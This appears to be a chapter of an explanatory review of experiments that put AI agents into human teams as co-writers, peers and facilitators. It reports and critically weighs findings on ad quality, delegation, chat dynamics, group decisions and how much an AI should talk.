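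### Clicks and cost on X

In January and February 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on X, taking one or two from each team. They divided them into 400 campaigns of five and gave each campaign its own set of 133 ZIP codes, so that no two campaigns competed for the same audience. Over 20 days, the advertisements appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. The average was fewer than four clicks per advertisement, which is enough to compare large groups of advertisements but not individual ones.

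The two kinds of team did about equally well. With text and image quality held equal, people clicked on the human-AI advertisements about 2% less often. The standard error implies a 95% range from 7% less often to 3% more, so a large difference in clicks in either direction is unlikely. Each click on a human-AI advertisement cost 11 cents more, with a range from 31 cents less to 53 cents more.

The ratings did predict results on X. Advertisements with better text drew more clicks, and those with better images paid less for each click. An extra point for text went with about 3.4% more clicks. Since the human-AI advertisements scored about 0.32 points higher for text, that advantage should be worth

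0.32 × 3.4% ≈ 1.1%

more clicks, which is far too small to notice in the overall comparison. By the same method, Ju and Aral estimate that better text made readers spend about 2% longer on the think tank's report.

Ju and Aral's companion paper, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025), looks only at the human-AI teams. It reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the text rating went with a 7.0% higher click rate, while the same increase in the image rating went with a cost per click that was 30 cents, or 3.9%, lower. MIT Sloan's press release, *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), credits the text with both gains, but the saving came from the images.

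### Talk about the task and other talk

Pairit logged every message, and GPT-4o mini sorted the messages by type. For people working with the agent, the share of messages about the task (its content or how to do it) was about nine percentage points higher than for people in human pairs. Their share of social and emotional messages, such as jokes, worries and apologies, was about 11 points lower. Among human pairs, the share of talk about the task fell from 41% in the first third of the session to 31% in the last. In pairs with an agent, it stayed at around 55%, counting messages from both the person and the agent.

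Ju and Aral argue that an AI partner spares people the effort of getting along with a colleague, which leaves more attention for the work. That is plausible, but the agent was also prompted to ask questions, make suggestions and get approval for each step, and people who answer such messages are talking about the task. Judging by the message counts in the first version, the agent also sent roughly 90 messages per session and its partner 35. A quieter agent might have produced a different pattern.

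The kind of message associated with good results depended on the partner. The table shows the estimated change when a person's share of one kind of message was ten percentage points higher.

| Ten points more of a person's messages were | Partner | Advertisements submitted | Text rating | Image rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the task | Human | −0.42 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| About the task | AI | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
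| Social or emotional | Human | +0.42 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Social or emotional | AI | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The top and bottom halves of the table show nearly the same finding, because a message about the task is by definition not a social one. By far the largest effect is on the output of human pairs. People whose messages to a human partner were more social submitted more advertisements, but for people working with the agent, the kind of message made almost no difference to how many they submitted.

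Small talk may have helped two strangers work together. But nobody randomly assigned people to chat, so doing well could instead have given pairs more time for small talk. A pair that can't work out what to do will also talk about the task a lot and submit little. In the first version, Ju and Aral found that human pairs' messages about the content expressed confusion or asked for clarification more often than those in human-AI teams.

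These partners were strangers, like most of the Procter & Gamble pairs, so small talk may matter less to colleagues who already get along. Each agent had only one human partner, so the experiment couldn't show how an agent affects communication between human members. A study of student teams examined that question.

### Handing over the text

Ju and Aral measure delegation as the share of the text that a person's partner wrote. Agents wrote about 59% on average. In human pairs the average is always 50%, because the two partners' shares add up to 100%. People working with an agent made about 60% fewer edits themselves, and they kept roughly three quarters of what the agent contributed.

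Among people who worked with the agent, delegating all the writing rather than none of it was associated with submitting 1.4 fewer advertisements and with text rated 0.30 points higher. The text of people who delegated more was also closer to the average for human-AI teams, as measured with embeddings, so heavy delegation came with less variety. The proposals that Procter & Gamble staff wrote with AI similarly resembled one another.

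These differences are too small to explain most of the agent's advantage in text. Nine points more talk about the task would add about 0.03 points to the text rating, as would delegating 59% of the text instead of 50%. Together they would account for less than a fifth of the 0.32-point gap. This estimate is rough because it treats correlations as causes, but it suggests that the text was better mainly because GPT-4o wrote decent copy and filled in the blanks, and only a little because people changed how they worked.

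The logs also show that in the three minutes after people first praised an agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points compared with the three minutes before. A human partner's share didn't rise after praise. Ju and Aral conclude that signs of competence lead people to hand over more work to an AI in particular. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent needed permission before it acted. If it proposed a headline and its partner replied "love it", the reply was both praise and permission to type the headline in.

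### Matching personalities

The first version also included results on matching the agent's personality to the person's, which are now in the companion paper, published in *PNAS* in 2026. Ju and Aral used the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists measure most often: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They measured each participant's traits with ten questions. Each agent's prompt described a personality that was high or low on each trait, chosen at random. Pairing each of the five human traits with each of the five agent traits gives 25 combinations.

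The three largest effects were all harmful. Overall quality fell by 0.39 standard deviations when extraverted people worked with a conscientious agent, by 0.29 when conscientious people worked with an agreeable one, and by 0.26 when neurotic people worked with a conscientious one. But extraverted people wrote better copy with an extraverted agent, as did conscientious and open people with a conscientious agent. No simple rule, such as that opposites work well together, fits all these results.

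It would be premature to choose an agent's personality based on these results. The prompts changed the agent's language only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on measures such as how often it asked permission, so a much larger effect on the finished advertisements would be surprising. In the chat logs of the three worst pairings, the agent questioned its partner a little less and took direction a little more, which offers a partial explanation. But Ju and Aral tested all 25 pairings instead of predicting a few in advance, and they say that a focused replication is the natural next step. No pairing had a reliable effect on how people rated the teamwork.

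In March 2025, Ju and Aral reported that neurotic people working with a neurotic agent got more clicks on X, but this is no longer among the field results in the companion paper. They also have a commercial interest in the subject. According to MIT Sloan, they co-founded Pairium AI, which develops AI personalisation.

Even if the findings about pairings are correct, they would be hard to apply in a larger group. An agent shared by an extravert and a conscientious colleague can't suit both with one personality, and if it changed its manner for each of them, everyone in the chat would see the change.

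## Student teams with an AI peer

In autumn 2025, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, put an AI in small teams of students who had to decide whether to rescue a stranded climber. In every team, the AI talked more than either student, and the students built on their teammates' messages less than students in all-human teams did. In a second experiment, 17 teams met weekly with an AI teammate. Students with an encouraging AI always rated it less helpful than students with a challenging AI rated theirs, but by the end they rated their own teamwork higher. Both experiments were small, and neither varied how much the AI talked, so they are only indirect evidence of how much it should talk.

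### The rescue decision

Nia Nixon and her colleagues published the first experiment in July 2026 as *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 80 undergraduates took part, and each team discussed a mountain rescue in a shared text chat for about 18 minutes. The team had to decide whether to send rescuers up after a climber as a storm approached, and justify its choice to the authority that would approve it. Midway through, the researchers revealed that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route, so the teams also had to consider what rescuers owe to someone reckless.

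Seventeen teams had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and was prompted to act as a peer and avoid the service language of a chatbot. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, reports that the researchers limited it to 50 tokens per message (roughly 35 to 40 words). If it dominated the chat, it probably did so by posting often, since it could not write long messages.

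### How to measure whether people respond to each other

Nixon's team analysed the chats with Group Communication Analysis. As *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2024) explains, the method combines a measure of what messages mean with statistics designed for data that arrive in sequence. Much as with the embeddings in the brainstorming studies, software calculates how similar the messages are to one another. Each member gets six scores:

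- participation, or how much the member contributes
- internal cohesion, or how closely their messages resemble their own earlier ones
- responsivity, or how much their messages take up what teammates have written
- social impact, or how much teammates take up what they have written
- newness, or how much of what they write has not come up before
- communication density, or how much meaning they fit into each turn

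A simplified example shows how responsivity works. Suppose Maya sends two messages. The first, about whether a helicopter can fly in the wind, has a similarity of 0.30 with Leo's last message and 0.10 with Priya's. The second, about what the rescue would cost, has similarities of 0.04 and 0. Her responsivity is

(0.30 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.11

Most pairs of short messages have little in common, so even an attentive member scores low.

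The method measures how much content a message shares with the one it answers. "Good point, I agree" would score low because it shares almost nothing with the earlier message, while a flat contradiction that reuses the same words would score high. A drop in responsivity therefore means that people built less on each other's messages, but it doesn't show that they were less polite or stopped reading.

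### The most talkative member

Clever Lamarr ranked first for participation in all 16 of its teams, and first or joint first for internal cohesion in 14. But it scored significantly lower than the students on newness and communication density, so its messages added less new information than theirs. The students didn't ignore it, though, as its responsivity and social impact were not reliably different from theirs.

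The table compares the students in the two kinds of team, using the figures that SmarterArticles gives.

| Average per student | Two students and an AI | Three students | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 | Significant |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 | Significant |
| Belonging (feeling valued, accepted and connected) | 4.58 | 5.27 | On the borderline |

Responsivity and social impact were both about a third lower in the AI teams. Students in those teams also reported significantly lower status, meaning they felt that voice and influence were shared less equally. Messages from students in both kinds of team scored about the same on newness, density and internal cohesion. Students in the AI teams were therefore still contributing ideas, but their ideas connected less with what others had written.

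Students also felt less valued in the teams where the AI took up more of the conversation, with a correlation of −0.52. With only 16 teams, the 95% range runs from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the link could be very strong or close to nothing. The cause is also unclear, since an AI that posts constantly could make people feel unimportant, or two students who don't get on could write little and leave the AI with a bigger share.

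SmarterArticles emphasizes another finding, that each student participated less in the AI teams even though these had fewer students to share the conversation. But every team had three members, counting the AI, and the standard version of the method compares each member's share of the contributions with an equal split. If an AI makes 44% of the contributions, the two students must average 28%, whereas three students always average 33%. If Nixon's team used the standard version, the finding necessarily follows from how much the AI talked and isn't separate evidence that it silenced anyone.

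The researchers call the social downside "immediate rather than emergent" because four tests around the midway revelation found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of team was changing. With 33 teams, such tests could easily miss a moderate change. "Immediate" here means only that the gap was present in the first half of an 18-minute chat.

### Two students against three

The AI teams had two humans and the comparison teams had three. This is the right comparison for someone who wants to replace one of three colleagues with an AI, since losing the colleague is part of the change. But it can't show what happens when an AI joins a pair who already work together, because the experiment didn't include pairs of students without an AI.

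Belonging could easily be lower because there was one fewer person to feel connected to. The effect on responsivity is harder to guess. Two people alone in a chat have nobody else to answer, so pairs without an AI might have scored higher than the groups of three. In that case, the AI would have lowered responsivity by more than the measured difference. Graffius adds that the language measures may work differently with different numbers of participants.

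He lists other limits too. The AI teams included only three men, so the researchers could repeat their analysis for women but not for men. The teams were new and had no leader, and the experiment had no strong measure of whether they made good decisions. Graffius concludes that the experiment shows the harm done by one talkative, repetitive AI, not by AI teammates in general. That seems right, although a group that adds a cheap chatbot without deciding when it should speak is likely to get a similar AI.

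The model matters as well. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores current models on skills such as handling conflict and taking initiative. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 82.2, while the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 51.7. If small models lag that far behind today, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was presumably a poor teammate by current standards. A better model would probably repeat itself less, but it might not talk less, because it may have more to add.

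### An agent with triggers and a cap

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams in an undergraduate course for its second experiment, with data from 48 students. Each team had about three students and an AI called Alex Ivy, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The teams chatted for roughly ten minutes a week. Alex Ivy kept the same role throughout but did not remember individual students from week to week.

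The researchers randomly gave nine teams a challenging version of the agent and eight a supportive one.

| | Challenging agent | Supportive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Ask "what if" when the team agreed too quickly, and raise the interests of people it had overlooked | Invite quiet members to speak, and point out contributions that nobody had acknowledged |
| Forbidden to | Lecture or give final answers | Propose solutions or judge ideas |
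| Question marks per 100 words | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Exclamation marks per 100 words | 0.1 | 6.2 |
| Tentative words (such as "maybe") per 100 words | 7.0 | 2.0 |

The supportive agent used an exclamation mark about every 16 words. It asked surprisingly few questions, given that it was supposed to get people to talk. Its job was similar to that of the facilitators in the next section.

Both versions of the agent could speak without a student calling on them. A separate software component, the action manager, monitored the chat for certain conditions, such as a team converging too fast or a member falling silent. When it detected one, it prompted the agent to speak and specified the condition. The language model then wrote a message to address that condition and did not have to decide when to speak. In the first week, the researchers had instead put the conditions in the agent's prompt and left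 the model to apply them. They changed this after the course instructor commented on the agent, and also slightly loosened the restrictions on both roles.

The platform also limited the agent to roughly 30% of turns so that it would not crowd out the students. In a team of three students and an AI, an equal share would be 25%, so an agent that used its full allowance would still post more than the average student.

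### Language, helpfulness and teamwork

The researchers analysed the first, second, fourth and fifth sessions. They left out the third because of a technical fault and the sixth because its task instructions were much longer. Nixon and colleagues report that students' language, their ratings of the agent and their ratings of the team changed at different speeds.

From the first session, students used more social words when replying to the supportive agent than to the challenging one, and the difference did not grow. The researchers tested such differences by shuffling the labels "challenging" and "supportive" among the 17 teams 10,000 times and counting how often a gap as large appeared by chance. For social words, it appeared in 9.5% of shuffles, so the evidence for this pattern is weak. There is stronger evidence that students talked to both agents differently from how they talked to each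 other, with less agreement, fewer social words and fewer exclamation marks.

Teams rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more than in those where it wrote less. Students' trust in AI before the course predicted neither their ratings nor how these changed. The supportive agent got lower ratings in every session, probably because it wasn't allowed to comment on the task itself.

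Teams' views of their own collaboration changed slowly. After each session, students rated whether their team had combined different ideas, built on one another's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive agent started with lower ratings than the others and finished with higher ones, and only 1.5% of random shuffles of the data produced a pattern that strong. The use of positive words in students' spoken reflections followed a similar pattern. A chance bad start could explain why the teams with the supportive agent caught up, but not why they overtook the others.

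Students described the supportive agent as an "annoying cheerleader" and a "yes-man", and the teams that found their agent least helpful improved the most, with a correlation of 0.64, so the encouragement may not be what eventually helped. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that these teams may have bonded over having to put up with the agent.

The change of software after the first session is another possible cause. The first version of the supportive agent may have been so restricted that loosening the rules helped its teams more, and those teams' low starting point comes from that version. Nixon and colleagues argue that the change can't have distorted the comparison because both roles changed in the same way at the same time, but the same change could still have affected the two roles differently. The researchers also say that they noticed the crossover in the same data they used to test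 it, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

Every team in the experiment had an AI, so the results can show how the two kinds of agent compare, but not whether either kind was better than no agent.

### Borrowed words

An AI's choice of words can also affect how people talk to each other. In the first experiment in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people answered five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. The researchers told ChatGPT to sound warm and empathetic with some people and formal with others. The word "sorry" came up for 35 people with the empathetic version and three with the formal one. Everyone then had a face-to-face interview of about five minutes with an experimenter who didn't know which version they had used.

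Riedl and colleagues tested whether people reuse an AI's words when they speak. They counted how many words in each spoken remark matched those the AI had shown that person, and how many matched those it had shown a random person in the other group. They needed this comparison because people who have just worked on complaints about streaming films will talk about streaming films whatever the AI wrote. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79, or about one extra matching word in every five remarks. In a stricter analysis, seeing a word from the AI made people 16% more likely to use it, with a 95% range from about 1% to 36%. The effect is probably real but small, and people were speaking to an interviewer rather than a teammate.

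The second experiment used 20 actual teams of three or four people, who spent 40 minutes on a video call solving a puzzle about cursed treasure. During the call, an "AI" called the Puzzle Master played recorded messages at fixed intervals. Some teams got useful hints and others got misleading or pointless ones, in either a human or a robotic voice. Riedl and colleagues checked whether a team that had been calling the jewels "diamonds" switched to "gems" when the Puzzle Master used that word.

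On average, the share of mentions that used the Puzzle Master's word rose by 6 percentage points after it spoke, and by 15 points when it was helpful and sounded human. Teams also talked more about whatever it had just mentioned. Teams with unhelpful hints adopted its terms only for minor things, not for the main parts of the puzzle. About 77% of participants did not consider it part of the team, so an AI can apparently influence what a team discusses without being accepted as a teammate.

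Riedl and colleagues concede that a printed instruction sheet would probably have a similar effect. The Puzzle Master was closer to an instruction sheet than to a modern AI agent, since it couldn't hear the team. But a group can read and correct an instruction sheet before the meeting, which it can't do with an agent that writes its messages during the meeting.

In a result similar to the supportive agent's, teams given unhelpful hints in a robotic voice seemed the closest, judging by their pronouns, while those given unhelpful hints in a human voice seemed the least close. Riedl and colleagues suspect that people unite more easily against something that obviously isn't one of them. But there were only five teams of each kind, and how often people say "we" is a rough guide to how close they feel.

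### The AI pilot that was a person

In the rescue experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of having an AI in the team from the effect of having that particular AI. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) came closer to separating them by having a person pose as the AI. Teams of three flew a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One pilot steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed. In 12 teams, the third pilot was Alice, whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI but who was an expert member of the research team speaking through a voice changer. The other 10 teams consisted of three beginners.

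The teams with Alice got through significantly fewer rings. The difference was reliable for the medium and small rings, which required closer coordination, but not for the largest ones. The two real participants talked less and pressed their controls more often. Over three sessions they came to trust Alice more, but the performance gap remained.

There was no AI, so it is odd that Qin and colleagues partly blame its limited ability to adapt. The simplest explanation is that people flew differently because they believed they had an AI teammate. They may have tried to correct for mistakes they expected it to make, which would explain the extra button presses. The drop in conversation can't be the main cause, because the gap was just as clear in trials where nobody was allowed to speak.

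Other explanations are possible. The expert was told to behave consistently, which could have made Alice a rigid partner. The expert also flew with a keyboard and an ordinary monitor, while everyone else wore a headset. The all-human teams took part in an earlier phase of the study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment would have been stronger if the same expert had flown with some teams as Alice and with others openly as a person. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) examines the reverse case, where people don't realise that a teammate is an AI.

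### How much an AI should talk

None of these experiments randomly varied the AI's share of the conversation, so their results don't show how much it should talk. They do suggest some mistakes to avoid in setting that share.

One is to use the same cap for every group. If an AI takes a share *s* of the turns in a group with *n* people, each person averages

(1 − s) ÷ n

and the AI talks more than the average person whenever its share is above 1 ÷ (n + 1). The table applies the 30% cap to groups of different sizes.

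| People in the group | Equal share for each member, including the AI | Average share per person if the AI takes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 25% | 23% |
| 5 | 17% | 14% |
| 8 | 11% | 9% |

The cap on turns keeps the AI slightly below each human in a pair, but in a group of eight it allows the AI more than three times as many turns as the average person. It also doesn't limit the length of messages, and longer messages take up more of everyone's attention.

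Another mistake would be to use people's helpfulness ratings to decide how much the AI should talk. The five-week experiment suggests that people rate an agent higher when it writes more, but in the rescue experiment, people felt less valued where the AI talked more. Both can be true, since a colleague who does all the talking can be useful and still discourage others. A company that collected only ratings of the AI would keep making it more talkative without noticing the effect on the people. It would also have to measure how much members respond to one another, which software can do from the chat.

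Even when an AI contributes only a modest share, it can get in the way if its timing is bad. In La Scala and colleagues' brainstorming experiment, the AI supplied about a quarter of the ideas, and students wrote fewer of their own only when the AI's ideas appeared live instead of in rounds. In a discussion, an agent could similarly give people time to answer each other before it posts. That would protect the exchanges that seem to have suffered in the rescue teams, although nobody has tested it there.

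It would also make sense for the AI's share of the conversation to depend on what it has to add. Clever Lamarr talked the most and contributed the least new information. The software that measured new information afterward could check each draft during the chat and discard those that mostly repeat earlier messages. This would be a stricter test than relevance, which was usually the only reason for speaking that the models generated in Wang and colleagues' study. An agent could still speak at length when it has information that the others don't.

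An AI can still influence what people discuss when it talks less. The Puzzle Master spoke only at fixed intervals, yet it changed the teams' vocabulary and topic. A group that wants to form its own view of a problem should probably discuss it before the AI speaks.

Researchers could settle most of this with a straightforward experiment. They could put the same agent in groups of three students, randomly cap it at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of turns, and compare these groups with groups of three students who have no AI. The task should have a right answer, so that researchers can measure whether groups decide better with the agent. If they do, a small loss of belonging might be worth accepting, but we can't determine that from the rescue experiment.

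## An AI facilitator in group decisions

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI facilitator could help 138 groups of three people choose between job candidates. With the facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without one, even though the AI had no access to the candidates' ratings. Two larger studies found no such benefit, probably in part because most of their groups already agreed without help.

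### The hidden profile task

In a hidden profile task, each member of a group has only some of the facts, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling them. Psychologists have used these tasks since the 1980s to study why groups make poor decisions.

In this version, the groups were hiring a professor. Each candidate had ten ratings, on things like teaching and funding, and participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members could see the same four ratings, and each could also see two that the others could not. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings.

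| Ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that everyone saw | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The two that only member 1 saw | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The two that only member 2 saw | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The two that only member 3 saw | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Member 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A, one for B and two for C, and so starts by favouring A. Counting the same way, member 2 favours B and member 3 favours C. A vote at this point would be a three-way tie.

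If the members discuss only what they all know, C looks best. Comparing totals doesn't help either. Across the three members' sheets, A has 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 exceptional ratings, B has 5 and C has 7, because all three members count C's two public ratings. The members have to name the ratings one by one to find out that A is best.

Groups often fail to pool what their members know. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, describe two well-documented reasons. People mention facts that everyone has more often than facts only they have, and they tend to share information that supports the option they already prefer.

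### How the facilitator decided when to write

The facilitator ran on GPT-5 and could send three kinds of message. A summary listed the ratings that members had mentioned so far. A nudge invited a quiet member to contribute. A devil's-advocate message made the case for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The software followed these steps:

1. Every ten seconds, it checked the chat for new messages from participants.
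2. If it found one, GPT-5 scored each of the three kinds of message from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment.
3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the facilitator stayed silent.
4. Before sending the message, the software checked whether anyone had posted in the meantime. If so, it threw the draft away and started again with the updated chat.

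GPT-5's prompt listed what should raise or lower each score. For example, a nudge should score higher when someone hasn't spoken in the last eight to ten lines, and lower when the discussion has just started. The prompt described scores of 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one, so in practice the facilitator wrote only when GPT-5 rated the need as strong.

This method makes silence the default, whereas the models in Wang and colleagues' timing test almost never considered waiting. The last step also removes stale remarks, which Charlie's operators had to do by hand. But the facilitator needs a lull long enough to score the chat and write a message. Messages in these groups were typically 14 seconds apart, and in a larger or faster group the software might have to discard most of its drafts.

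Córdova and colleagues used pilot conversations to help choose the threshold of 70, but they didn't compare it with other thresholds or with a fixed schedule. The experiment therefore shows that the intervention as a whole worked, but not whether the timing was responsible.

The facilitator did not know which candidate was best, or any rating that members had not mentioned in the chat. But the prompt for the shared version listed which member held which kind of rating, such as funding or teaching, so the AI could ask the right person for a missing rating without knowing what it was. A facilitator in a real office would rarely have such a list.

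The devil's-advocate messages also only loosely fit the definition of a facilitator, because the prompt asked for strong reasons to choose a rival candidate. An AI that doesn't know the answer could just as easily argue against the right candidate as against a wrong one.

### Private and shared messages

In a third of the groups, each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. In another third, one facilitator wrote to the whole group. The rest had no facilitator. After chatting for at least five minutes, each member voted separately, and everyone got a $1.50 bonus if all three had voted for the best candidate. The second row of the table is back-calculated from the published odds ratios.

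| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| All three voted for the same candidate | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| All three voted for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Private ratings of the best candidate that members shared, on average | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of public ratings | baseline | 52% less | 38% less |
| Participants who saw a nudge | none | 22% | 59% |

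Both kinds of facilitator raised the number of correct groups from 15 to 26. With so few groups, the benefit could be anything from slight to very large.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from getting groups to agree. Groups with a facilitator voted unanimously far more often, but when they did, they were only slightly more likely to be right (70% with private messages and 68% with shared ones, compared with 65% without a facilitator). They also unanimously chose the wrong candidate a little more often, in 11 or 12 groups compared with 8.

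The result is still useful, because agreement was part of the task and most of the additional agreements were on the right candidate. But the facilitator's advantage might be smaller in the many real committees that decide by majority vote, because some of the groups without a facilitator probably split two to one in favour of A, which would have been enough to choose A.

The two kinds of facilitator may have worked differently. Members shared reliably more private ratings of the best candidate only when the messages went to the whole group, and repeated public ratings reliably less only when the messages were private. But on both measures, the difference between the two kinds of facilitator could be due to chance.

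Córdova and colleagues also worked out how many members of each group had seen enough ratings to tell that A was best.

| Members who could tell that A was best | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 groups agreed on A (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

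Groups with a facilitator did better in both rows, so the facilitator must have done more than bring out facts. The researchers suggest that private messages helped people accept information that contradicted their first choice. A less flattering explanation is possible for the top row, because member 1 favours A from the start. A group can get the right answer without pooling any information if the other two give way to member 1, and a facilitator that encourages agreement would make this more common.

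Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on all eight survey questions, and seven of the differences were reliable. The largest difference, 0.56 points on a five-point scale, was in how much it felt like collaborating. Some people with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". A team that wants to try an AI facilitator should probably start with shared messages, since participants preferred them and the decisions were equally good.

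Each group was three strangers who met once, by text, to solve a problem with a right answer. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the task would have been harder if all three members had the same wrong first choice. They did not compare the AI with a trained human facilitator. They also worry that groups used to a facilitator could become worse at organising themselves.

### More facts but no better decisions

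Alsobay and colleagues used the harder version. Their 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Each city had ten facts, some good, some bad and some irrelevant. With one point added for each good fact and one subtracted for each bad fact, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and its closest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But on each member's own facts, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five started out favouring Myloria.

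Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a message beforehand asking them to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as a facilitator, and some had an AI facilitator running on GPT-4o. The AI wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Its job was to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons.

| | No facilitator | One message beforehand | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
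|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Facts mentioned were enough to favour Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants without training, so this comparison is weak evidence about professionals. The AI was more persistent than they were and addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some people found this helpful, but one said it "singled me out", which is an argument for sending nudges privately.

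The extra facts did not lead to better choices. The differences in the bottom row of the table are small enough to be due to chance. In about 60% of the groups with an AI facilitator or none, members had mentioned enough facts to show that Eldoron was best, yet far fewer groups chose it. Members seemed to give more weight to facts about Myloria than to facts about Eldoron, perhaps because they kept judging new information by their first impression.

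The AI's messages may also have hindered the discussion. They averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators, which added about 550 words of reading to a ten-minute chat. Participants rated the AI as more distracting than the human facilitators, and some said they felt rushed.

### More messages but the same balance

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a decision with no right answer. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money between three charities, and did this three times with different charities. The money was real, $7,200 in total, and the more a group's members agreed, the more influence the group had on the final donations.

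The main experiment had 225 groups and two AI facilitators, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One mostly summarised, while the other checked for a list of problems, such as one person dominating or a group getting stuck between two options, and wrote only when it found one. Every group also had a round without a facilitator.

| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
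|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement during the discussion (on a scale up to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Messages from the facilitator | 0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement, and the three people's shares of the conversation barely changed. Most participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said this was because it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The name may be slightly unfair, because counting messages can miss a quiet person's one important remark. But participants' ratings just after each round don't show that they felt more heard with a facilitator, so there is little evidence for the claim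 of greater inclusion.

The facilitators also seem to have affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Neither facilitator had instructions to favour any charity. The researchers suspect that when a facilitator repeated someone's unusual proposal, the group began to treat it as a starting point. If so, even a neutral summary can change a decision. But they hadn't planned to study this, and repetition alone doesn't explain why this particular charity received less.

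The problem-spotting facilitator reported a problem in more than half of its checks. Its most common report was that a group was agreeing too quickly or without giving reasons (636 times). It reported that a group was stuck between two options 253 times. Nobody compared these judgements with those of human observers, so the earlier question of whether software can recognise when a group is stuck remains open. Many of the groups that agreed quickly may simply have agreed, since the typical group without a facilitator ended with a perfect agreement score. Some participants who preferred no facilitator said that it disrupted the discussion, and unwanted mediation also came up in the office teams described in the next section.

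### Why the results differ

The studies differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure which difference mattered. The table lists the main ones.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues | Parisi and colleagues (main experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that only some members had | Yes | Yes | No |
| First preferences | A different candidate for each member | The same wrong city for everyone | Each person's own view of the charities |
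| Agreement | Half of groups unanimous without a facilitator | About 90% unanimous across all conditions | Typical final score of 100 out of 100 without a facilitator |
| Rule for the best answer | Participants knew it | Participants had to judge the facts themselves | No right answer |
| When the AI wrote | When a score passed 70 | Every 90 seconds | When the model judged it useful |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

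The most important difference between the studies is probably how often groups agreed without help. Half of the hiring groups failed to, so a facilitator that brought members together had plenty of room to improve the result. In the other two studies, most groups agreed without a facilitator. The city groups usually agreed on the wrong city, so a facilitator would have had to break up the agreement to help them.

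The hiring task also had a simple counting rule. The AI's summary listed each candidate's exceptional ratings, so once members had mentioned enough ratings, the summary nearly gave the answer. The summaries of the cities' pros and cons left people to decide how much each one mattered, and the first impression could bias those judgments.

The devil's-advocate messages may have helped too, since the facilitator in the city task had nothing like them. The newer model may also have helped. The obvious next experiment is to give the hiring facilitator to groups choosing a city, which would be fairly easy because Alsobay and colleagues have released their software and data. Until then, it is reasonable to expect a facilitator to help a team whose members can't agree and hold different pieces of the answer. There is less reason to expect it to help a team that is confident in a wrong answer.

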